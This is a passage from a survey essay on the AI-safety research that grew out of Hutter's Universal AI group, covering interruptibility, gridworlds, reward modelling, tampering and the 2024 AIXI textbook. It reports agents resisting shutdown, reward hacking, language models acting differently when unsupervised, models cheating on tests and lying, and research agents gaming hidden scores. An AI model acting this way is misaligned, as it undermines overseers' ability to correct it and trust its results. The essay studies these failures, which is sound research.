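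Both replies rely on a preference for simple hypotheses. This is compatible with the 2022 argument, in which the agent takes a strange hypothesis about its reward seriously, because that agent already acts on the world and the strange hypothesis need not be much longer than the intended one. The subroutine would have to add a channel of influence that it had never observed. How well the argument applies to real neural networks depends on how far they share this preference for short descriptions, which is an empirical question.

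### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers usually train a language model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original "base" model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied this penalty theoretically as a safeguard. Cohen was by then at the University of California, Berkeley.

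The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision, the divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

If the base policy takes an action once in 1,000 times and the new policy always takes it, the penalty is about 10 bits. If the base policy never takes it, the penalty is infinite. The penalty would be an excellent safeguard if the base policy were the trusted human, but the base policy is only a prediction of that human. A good predictor gives some probability to actions the human would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A new policy that copies the predictor exactly therefore incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the human is infinite.

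Cohen and colleagues then proved that this gap can be large enough to matter. Suppose that the predictor is an ideal Bayesian one with a universal prior, and that something unprecedented happens, an event $E$. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy that exceeds it and whose total penalty from then on is less than

$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)\ \text{bits}.$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $U$ is the utility function, $\xi$ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

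The proof resembles the one for the dogmatic prior. For every program in the predictor's mixture, another behaves identically until $E$ happens and then switches to pursuing reward. The second program is longer only by the number of bits in the formula. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can distinguish them, so the second keeps its share of the weight. If the extra length is 30 bits, the predictor gives the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the new policy can make the switch for a penalty of at most 30 bits. An average allowance of 0.001 bits per step adds up to 1,000 bits over a million steps, which is more than enough to cover that penalty.

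More training data hardly helps. The data affects the bound only through how complicated an event must be to count as unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this threshold grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem fits with their claim that imitation is safe. Sampling from the predictor will almost never produce an event with a probability of one in a billion. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns more reward, and it can make such an event certain.

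The theorem covers ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained model exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They concede that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment also does not test the assumption that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple.

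Their remedy is a base policy that builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which describes an imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain, and proves the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent constrained to act much like such an imitator could not exploit the probabilities that a Bayesian predictor assigns out of ignorance. The imitator requires too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

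## Safety research by former members at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Many of these models of tampering and shutdown came from people who were still writing papers with Hutter. Former members at AI companies studied the same dangers with new colleagues and increasingly used neural networks.

### Agents that do not learn to resist interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau, at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, asked what an agent learns when people sometimes have to stop it. They describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing when this happens, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

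Their remedy is to let an interruption take over the agent's actions for a while, so that it does not look like part of the environment. After a history $h$, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+(1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, $I(h)$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits how often the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any takeover policy, some sequence of $\theta_t$ approaching 1 still lets it learn to act optimally, as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. "Optimally" can be taken in either the strong or the weak sense that Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop in the same place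 never learns what lies beyond it.

One of their examples has two rooms and a discount factor of 0.5. In room 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to room 2 for a reward of 1. In room 2, moving back gives another reward of 1, but at least half the time an interruption forces an action with a reward of 0. Staying in room 1 forever is worth 1.8. Moving back and forth is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore avoids the room where people can interrupt it.

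Whether a learning algorithm does this depends on a small detail. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action. It therefore values moving to room 2 at $1+0.5\times 2=2$ and staying at $0.9+0.5\times 2=1.9$, however often people interrupt it. Sarsa uses the action taken next, $a_{t+1}$, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid room 2. Q-learning is an "off-policy" method because it learns the value of the best policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible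 and Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

They then turned to universal agents. AIXI explores too little for this purpose, so they took Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent from 2011 and made its bursts of exploration more frequent, with a probability of roughly $1/(2\sqrt t)$ in cycle $t$ instead of $1/t$. This allows an interruption to take effect with probability $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$, which is about 93% after a million cycles, compared with about 62% under the original schedule. They proved that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment.

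Orseau and Armstrong presented this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that an agent can learn very well without resisting, but this depends on the agent ignoring future interruptions when it plans. They left open whether policy-search methods, which include the usual algorithms for training language models, can have the same property. They also thought that scheduled shutdowns might need a completely different solution, since an agent that knows it will be shut down at 2 a.m. should prepare for it. MIRI (2016) described the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it.

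### Nine small tests of safety

The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned interruption and other problems into small games for testing ordinary learning algorithms. Four of its eight authors came from Hutter's circle: Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg. Everitt listed both DeepMind and ANU as affiliations.

Each game takes place on a grid of at most 10×10 tiles and lasts at most 100 steps. Reaching a goal tile usually adds 50 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. The agent sees a reward $R$, while the researchers score it with a hidden performance function $R^*$ that captures what they want. The two functions differ in "specification" problems and are the same in "robustness" problems, where something else makes the task hard, such as a change in the layout after training.

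| Environment | Mistake it tests for | Earlier idea from Hutter's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Pressing a button that disables interruptions | Safe interruptibility |
| Side effects | Pushing a box where nobody can retrieve it | None |
| Absent supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when unsupervised | None |
| Boat race | Collecting points without completing laps | In part: the 2017 model of corrupted reward |
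| Tomato watering | Wearing a bucket that makes all tomatoes look watered | Ring and Orseau's delusion box |
| Whisky and gold | Drinking whisky that makes later actions random | The 2011 and 2016 models of self-modification |
| Lava world | Failing when the lava moves after training | None |
| Friend or foe | Failing to adapt to a helper or an opponent | None |
| Island navigation | Touching water while learning | None |

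Three of the nine have a clear predecessor in the circle's work. The boat race has a partial one, because the example came from OpenAI and the Canberra researchers only modelled it formally. The water in island navigation is not a trap, because the game restarts after the robot falls in and the loss is not permanent. Leike and colleagues developed the absent-supervisor game with Max Harms and others at MIRI.

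They trained two neural-network agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each game, using 20 runs and discarding the worst quarter. Both agents learned to collect high visible reward but scored badly on the hidden performance measure in four of the five specification games. In the boat race, an agent that steps back and forth over one arrow earns 3 points every two steps and loses 1 point per step, for a net 50 points in 100 steps. Completing laps earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor racing.

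The results of the fifth specification game matched the theory of interruption. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning and so learns off-policy, ignored the off-switch, while A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable it. Off-policy learning kept Rainbow from resisting interruption, but it was a weakness in the whisky game, where Rainbow did not account for its own future mistakes. It valued drinking the whisky as though it would then walk straight to the gold, when it would actually stagger about at random. When Rainbow was trained with Sarsa's on-policy target instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

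In the robustness games, Rainbow scored an average of −72.5 and A2C −78.5 when the lava moved. Both learned to cross the island, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Leike and colleagues considered specification problems the higher priority because an agent gains reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

These agents are now outdated. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the games, with 50 steps per game and no description of the aim. The table shows the average visible and hidden scores for two of the models, with estimates of the best possible hidden score.

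| Environment | GPT-5-mini, visible / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible / hidden | Best hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | about 40 |
| Off-switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 | about 40 |
| Side effects | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 | about 45 |
| Boat race | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 | about 45 |
| Tomato watering | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | about 15 |

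In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two tiles, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But good scores can be accidental, as in the off-switch game, where Qwen3 did well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

An agent can also get a low hidden score because it misunderstands the penalty, not because it is cheating. The forbidden tile in the absent-supervisor game subtracts 30 points, and the supervisor is absent half the time, so an agent that always takes the shortcut scores 15 points less on the hidden measure. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7 points. It took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that it did not understand the penalty.

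Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. In the boat race, the two largest ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In the absent-supervisor game, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. These scores are consistent with the model taking the long way when supervised and the shortcut otherwise, which is the behaviour the game was meant to detect.

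The researchers doubt that unclear instructions explain the failures, but one of their results suggests that the instructions matter. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, closing more than half the gap to Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

### Learning the reward from people

Both the gridworlds and Hutter's formula assume that the reward comes from outside. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and four colleagues let people supply it through simple comparisons. All six worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and two of them, Leike and Legg, came from Hutter's circle.

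The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or a simulation and learns to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network adjusts its predicted reward to fit the person's choices.

If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total predicted reward over a clip $\sigma$, the network gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

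$$\frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}}.$$

For totals of 2 and 1, this is about 0.73. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to about 0.71. To save effort, they trained several networks and asked people about the pairs the networks disagreed on most.

People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better when trained on human feedback than when the same algorithm was trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other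 cars. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip.

When people gave feedback only at the start of training, the agents exploited errors in the predicted reward. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. People could correct such errors by continuing to provide comparisons during training.

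Christiano and colleagues broke clearly with the Canberra approach. They used no universal prior, proved no theorem about optimality, and cited neither Hutter nor any work on AIXI. Their work was still linked to the tampering models, because Everitt, Hutter and colleagues counted learning from preferences among the methods that provide decoupled feedback, which they used to protect against corrupt rewards.

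### A research programme built on learned rewards

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) turned the method into a research programme. Leike, Everitt and Legg, three of its six authors, were from Hutter's circle. The paper proposed learning what people want separately from learning how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

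Leike and colleagues suggested "recursive reward modeling" for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Agents trained on simpler tasks would help people judge the next agent. A person could hardly read every draft by a novel-writing agent, but other agents could summarise the plot and check the grammar. In logical terms, judging a proposal $x$ directly is like checking a statement of the form $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$. With one assistant that replies with $y$, the statement becomes $\exists x\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$, and each further assistant adds another quantifier. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one stage to the next.

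Their argument that a suitable reward must exist reflects the Canberra theory. They take the set $H$ of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably and imagine a function that gives reward only if the history so far is in $H$. If $H$ is not empty, any agent that is optimal for this reward will behave acceptably. The reward must depend on the whole history, as in Hutter's setting. The argument does not help to find that reward, and the researchers treat learning it as the main difficulty.

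Leike and colleagues also distinguished two ways for an agent to get undeserved reward. In reward gaming, which they called possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, the agent exploits an error in the reward function, as the racing boat does. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their discussion of tampering drew on work by Everitt and Hutter, who had listed the parts an agent might attack, including people's feedback, the observations, the program and the memory that stores the reward. Leike and colleagues also cited Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on bad priors as evidence that even an agent with the right reward can fail by exploring too little.

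### Leike's work at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, Leike helped apply the preference method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask, and cites the 2018 programme as the source of its aim. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

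Besides rewarding models according to learned human preferences, developers now train them at large scale on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike writes that the newer kind of training made him nervous in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. He became more optimistic because Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025 in Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour and another model judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect. He credits the improvement to fairly simple additions to the models' training.

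Leike thinks that aligning systems whose work people cannot understand is an unsolved problem. He proposes building a system that is about as good as people at alignment research, and more trustworthy, and having it work on the problem. A commenter on his essay objected that closely related models would make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human science relies on independent groups to catch one another's errors. Leike suggests having models repeat important results, which would catch random errors but miss those that all the models share.

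Leike and four colleagues tested such a system on a narrow problem in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the faulty judgments of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising a more capable AI. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method recovers:

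$$\frac{\text{trained student's accuracy}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's accuracy}}.$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and correct labels gave 80% accuracy, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

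The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had foreseen. An agent could discover a hidden test answer by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. On coding problems, some agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding data. Another leading method brought no clear gain when the team tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system.

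In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had similar agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They report that the best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. Leike was not an author. Another version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and the researchers chose these failures partly because many of them already had public tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations only approximate real-world misalignment and that the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

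None of this work uses AIXI. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed more than 50 items by Leike's team and its collaborators between January 2025 and July 2026, and no title or summary mentions AIXI or a universal prior. The old problems remain, however, and a 2024 study on the same list showed that language models can learn to tamper with their own reward after training in simpler settings. Buck Shlegeris, whom Leike had thanked as a fellow student in 2016, was a co-author.

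### Everitt's diagrams of incentives

Everitt continued to focus more closely on why an agent would tamper. At DeepMind, he and his colleagues developed causal influence diagrams, which depict a decision problem using arrows from causes to their direct effects. One node represents the agent's decision, another its reward, and the rest facts about the world.

The tomato game needs four nodes: the robot's action, the number of wet tomatoes, the number that look wet, and the reward. The action affects how many tomatoes are wet, which affects how many look wet, which determines the reward. Because of the bucket, the action also directly affects how many look wet. An agent can have an incentive to control a node only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that node and on to the reward. In a 2021 paper with Legg and others, Everitt proved that in diagrams with one decision, whenever such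 a path exists, some choice of numbers creates the incentive.

Here, the robot has a reason to use the bucket because a path runs from its action through the appearance of the tomatoes to its reward. If honest work keeps seven of ten tomatoes wet and the bucket makes all ten look wet, the robot gets a reward of 7 for honest work and 10 for using the bucket. Suppose the designer replaces the arrow from appearance to reward with one from the wet tomatoes to the reward. Appearance then no longer affects the reward, so even if the robot uses the bucket, it is rewarded only for tomatoes that are actually wet.

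In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the observations it uses. The realistic agent from the 2016 work on self-modification already has no reason to replace its reward function. To remove the incentive to falsify observations, the researchers proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This removes the incentive to use the bucket to make dry tomatoes look watered only if the agent's beliefs are accurate enough for it to know that the bucket does not water them.

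The method requires someone to know the right diagram, and nobody writes one for a large neural network. More recently, Everitt has studied how to infer an agent's world model and goals from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), with Everitt as fourth author, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must encode a model of its environment in its policy. It also showed how to extract that model. For example, an agent given 100 attempts at an action can be asked to choose between two goals, succeeding at most $k$ times or succeeding more than $k$ times. If its choice switches as $k$ passes about 70, its policy reflects a success rate of about 70%.

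The theorem implies that a capable agent has a model of its environment even if its designers never gave it one, and safety researchers could in principle inspect that model. But the theorem assumes a Markov environment that the agent can fully observe, which is far simpler than Hutter's setting. It also doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step, which need not have such a model.

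*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and others, measures how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal. The researchers test the model on parts of a task, estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and compare this with what it achieves. If the parts suggest a success rate of 80% and the model manages 60%, it has left some of its ability unused. Most of the models tested fell short, and encouraging prompts had only a moderate effect. Legg-Hutter intelligence counts only reward, so it cannot distinguish unused ability from a lack of ability. The tests used models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

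### How much of the theory the papers use

The table sorts the main papers by how much they visibly draw on Universal AI. A paper "uses the theory" if its central definitions or proofs concern universal agents. It "keeps the problems" if it addresses questions the group had studied but with other methods.

| Paper | Year | Authors from Hutter's circle | Debt to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong on interruption | 2016 | Orseau | Uses the theory |
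| Leike and colleagues on gridworlds | 2017 | Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg | Keeps the problems |
| Christiano and colleagues on preferences | 2017 | Leike, Legg | None visible |
| Leike and colleagues on reward modelling | 2018 | Leike, Everitt, Legg | Keeps the problems |
| Everitt, Hutter and colleagues on reward tampering | 2021 | Everitt, Hutter | Keeps the problems |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Leike | None visible |
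| Richens and colleagues on world models | 2025 | Everitt | Keeps the problems, loosely |
| Goal-directedness of language models | 2025 | Everitt | Keeps the problems, loosely |
| Wen and colleagues on automated research | 2026 | Leike | None visible |

Only the oldest of the nine papers uses the theory itself. The two marked "loosely" could also be marked "none visible", since many researchers outside Canberra have studied world models and goals. Even the clearer cases don't prove that the ideas came from Hutter's group, because other groups were working on shutdown and faulty rewards at the same time. The evidence is strongest where researchers cite their own earlier papers, as they do for the delusion box and self-modification.

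The result also depends on which papers are counted. Cohen's safety work with Hutter still uses universal agents, but Cohen did it at universities. At DeepMind, Hutter, Catt and others kept working on the theory in their research on neural predictors, which was not mainly about safety. Leike was already at Anthropic when he co-wrote the 2025 paper on reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem, so he had not given up the theory, even though his safety research no longer used it.

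## The 2024 textbook and the community that continues the theory

Hutter was writing a textbook about AIXI with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, two of his last students in Canberra, while his former students at AI companies moved away from AIXI in their safety research. Chapman & Hall published *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* on May 28, 2024. It has 16 chapters in six parts and is about 500 pages long.

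### How the book came about

Much of the writing was part of Catt's doctorate, and the same Australian Research Council grant supported both the doctorate and the book. Catt reports that he made a major contribution to every chapter, and his name came first on the 2022 draft. His thesis includes only an adapted version of the book's opening chapter, because the whole book would have been too long. Catt and his two coauthors had submitted the book for publication by April 2022, two years before it appeared. All three had taught at ANU, where Hutter gave a course on the subject from 2010 to 2019.

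Catt wanted to show that Universal AI is a realistic route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argued that increasingly good approximations of AIXI would eventually reach it. The draft introduction compares AGI to the moon landing, which people did not achieve by building many rockets and hoping that one would work. The comparison is less convincing now, because companies developed large language models largely by experiment, without a full theory of why they work.

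Hutter and colleagues describe the book as both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), rather than a second edition. It is a prequel because it introduces the prerequisites much more gently, and a sequel because it covers twenty years of later work, including hard topics such as the grain of truth problem.

### The six parts

Part I has an introduction and a long chapter on probability, information theory and computability. The book is for students near the end of an undergraduate degree, and the chapter covers mathematics they may lack, so that they can work with probabilities over sequences and reason about what programs can and cannot compute. A reader with no experience of proofs would probably still struggle. In a separate part of his thesis, Catt worked with Michael Norrish on computer-checked proofs of the basic theorems about Kolmogorov complexity,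 including the theorem that no program can compute it.

Part II is about prediction, and a reader who knows Bayes' rule can start here. The draft introduction uses the example of continuing the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. The digits of $\pi$ and those of the fraction 355/113 both fit. Suppose $\pi$ starts with a weight of 0.6 and the fraction with 0.4. Both predict that the next digit is 2, so seeing a 2 leaves the weights unchanged. The digit after that is 6 for $\pi$ and 9 for the fraction, so seeing it rules out one of them.

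This part also teaches readers to program context tree weighting (CTW) and several variations of it. CTW is the prediction method behind the group's first practical agent. One variation, context tree switching, can change models partway through a sequence, which helps when a file changes from text to images.

For further reading on prediction, the draft cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that settled one of the prize problems in Hutter's 2005 book. Solomonoff's predictor leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop printing. It might give 0.5 to a 0 and 0.3 to a 1, which become 0.625 and 0.375 when rescaled to sum to 1. The original predictor can fail to find a simple pattern, such as every second bit repeating the one before it, when the remaining bits have no computable pattern. The 2011 result shows that the rescaled predictor can find such patterns.

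The five chapters of Part III cover agents, and they depend on the mixtures of Part II. Readers learn to express a task as a reward and to calculate the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the discount on the reward in cycle $k$. The theorems about asymptotic optimality depend on dividing by $\Gamma_t$. With $\gamma_k=0.95^k$, a steady reward of 0.6 has an undivided value of 12 in cycle 0 and about 0.07 in cycle 100. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ makes the value 0.6 in every cycle. Without the division, the gap in value between any agent and the best one would shrink to zero because later rewards count for so little, and every agent would be asymptotically optimal.

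The rest of Part III defines AIXI, compares standards of optimality, and introduces other universal agents and multi-agent settings. It is probably the hardest part for a newcomer.

Part IV requires some programming. Hutter and colleagues provide pseudocode and links to programs in Java and C so readers can build approximations of AIXI. The simplest, AIXI-MDP, assumes that what happens next depends only on the last observation and action, and it performs poorly when this is false. The next approximation combines CTW with Monte Carlo tree search.

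The draft also covers "compress and control", which estimates the value of an action without a model of the environment. The agent learns how often each situation came before each total reward, then reverses this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of an agent's past games ended with a total of 10 and half with 0. It took a certain action in a certain position in 30% of the good games and 10% of the bad ones. The probability of a good result is then

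$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.1}=0.75,$$

so the action is worth 7.5 there. Any good compression program can supply the probabilities.

Part V is a single chapter on feature reinforcement learning, Hutter's method of searching for a compact summary of the history. The chapter assumes some knowledge of ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Catt, one algorithm of this kind performed about as well as the CTW agent in a small fraction of the time.

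Part VI has a chapter on safety and one on philosophy. The authors use AIXI as a model of how an AGI would behave, and the safety chapter relies on the definitions in Part III. The draft introduction gives simple examples of badly chosen goals. An agent told to remove all suffering, for instance, could do so by killing every creature that can suffer. The authors also ask whether people would owe an AGI rights, and say they do not know.

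### AIXI's optimality in the two books

The two books differ most clearly in what their theorems prove about AIXI. On his page for the 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter writes of strong arguments that AIXI "behaves optimally in any computable environment". The 2024 book, written after Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors, has a chapter on optimality, which the 2005 book did not. One early reader found the newer book less optimistic about whether AIXI's behaviour approaches the best possible.

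The abstract still presents the older view, that AIXI is an optimal agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments. The draft introduction also claims that if an optimal agent exists for an environment, AIXI will eventually act as well as that agent. Every computable environment has an optimal policy under ordinary discounting, so the claim implies that AIXI is asymptotically optimal, which Orseau disproved in 2010. The claim leaves out a condition of Hutter's theorem, that a single policy must succeed in every environment in the class. A page later, the draft correctly reports Orseau's result and the finding that AIXI's other optimality properties are either trivial or highly dependent on the prior, but anyone who reads only the summary of the theory will overestimate AIXI.

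### A reading path for safety

Readers interested mainly in safety can skip about half of the book at first, including the chapters on CTW and approximations. A sensible order is chapter 3 on Bayesian prediction, chapters 6 to 8 on agents, AIXI and optimality, and then chapter 15 on safety, with chapter 2 for reference. Chapter 10, on settings with several agents, is also useful for questions about how AI systems would treat one another.

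On *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, Hutter suggests Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* to impatient students and calls it non-technical. It would also be a good first text for this path, followed by Everitt's 2018 thesis, which Catt recommends. The thesis reviews the safety literature and uses causal graphs to explain many of the problems.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in 2016 that rescaling and shifting rewards can change the behavior of AIXI, which may prefer death when all its rewards are negative. The draft introduction could mislead safety readers on this point, because it restricts rewards to the range from 0 to 1 on the grounds that such changes never affect what an agent does.

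The book's main gap is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. None of its 16 chapters is about embedded agency, although the grain of truth problem is related to it. The draft notes that the theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, and mentions an alternative measure of intelligence that Orseau and Ring proposed in 2012.

Later papers have begun to fill this gap. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct change to AIXI, in which the agent uses a universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The agent's actions are not computable, so the usual guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor do not cover them. The paper treats this approach as seriously neglected, and also recommends the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle.

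The book also predates several results from 2025 and 2026, including the theory of embedded agents by Meulemans and colleagues and Wyeth and Hutter's work on goals other than reward, which allows environments that produce only observations. No chapter is specifically about language models.

### Who praised the book

Legg's endorsement is the most prominent. He recommends the book to anyone who wonders whether mathematics can define superintelligence, and says it leads the reader from probability theory to "the safety of superintelligent machines". He has a clear stake in the book because he is Hutter's former student and co-author, and he co-founded the company where Hutter and Catt worked when it came out.

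The 2024 textbook also has an endorsement from Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of IDSIA, where Hutter worked for six years. Alan Dix of Swansea University, who has no obvious link to the group, praised the book's theoretical depth but added that its use in education would be "at an appropriate level". Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so even Dix's is weaker evidence than an independent review.

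Readers' opinions are more mixed. *New intro textbook on AIXI*, a 2024 post on the forum Less Wrong, welcomes a less dense introduction than the 2005 book. Its author expected few new results, but was judging by the table of contents. One person who had read the new book, and had just submitted a paper with Hutter, recommended it as a first introduction to AIXI. This reader found it much more readable than its predecessor, with slightly less detail in some definitions and only a little original mathematics. *Recommended Media*, a personal reading list, instead suggests reading the 2005 book first, though most newcomers would find it the harder of the two.

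Genewein and colleagues cited the textbook for the universal prior in their 2026 report on machine intelligence. The citation suggests that people at Google DeepMind use the textbook, but it isn't a sign of independent interest because Hutter co-wrote the report.

### What remains at ANU

ANU no longer has a research group devoted to universal AI. The school's *intelligent systems* page lists six groups, working on subjects such as robotics, planning and video games. It lists Hutter as an honorary professor and Quarel as a doctoral student.

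Quarel also belonged to a team at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, that applied singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn.

Kee Siong Ng and Samuel Yang-Zhao, who work on practical AIXI agents, are the most likely to continue the research in Canberra, although neither appears on ANU's page. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, they and a colleague wrote that, twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, nobody yet knew whether a good practical approximation was possible. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from the same line of research, considers the harm that agents can do to others while pursuing their own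 rewards, and surveys learning methods they could use, including approximations of AIXI. Individual researchers may therefore still be working on the theory at ANU, but new students can no longer join a group there as Leike or Catt did.

### The community hub and the symposia

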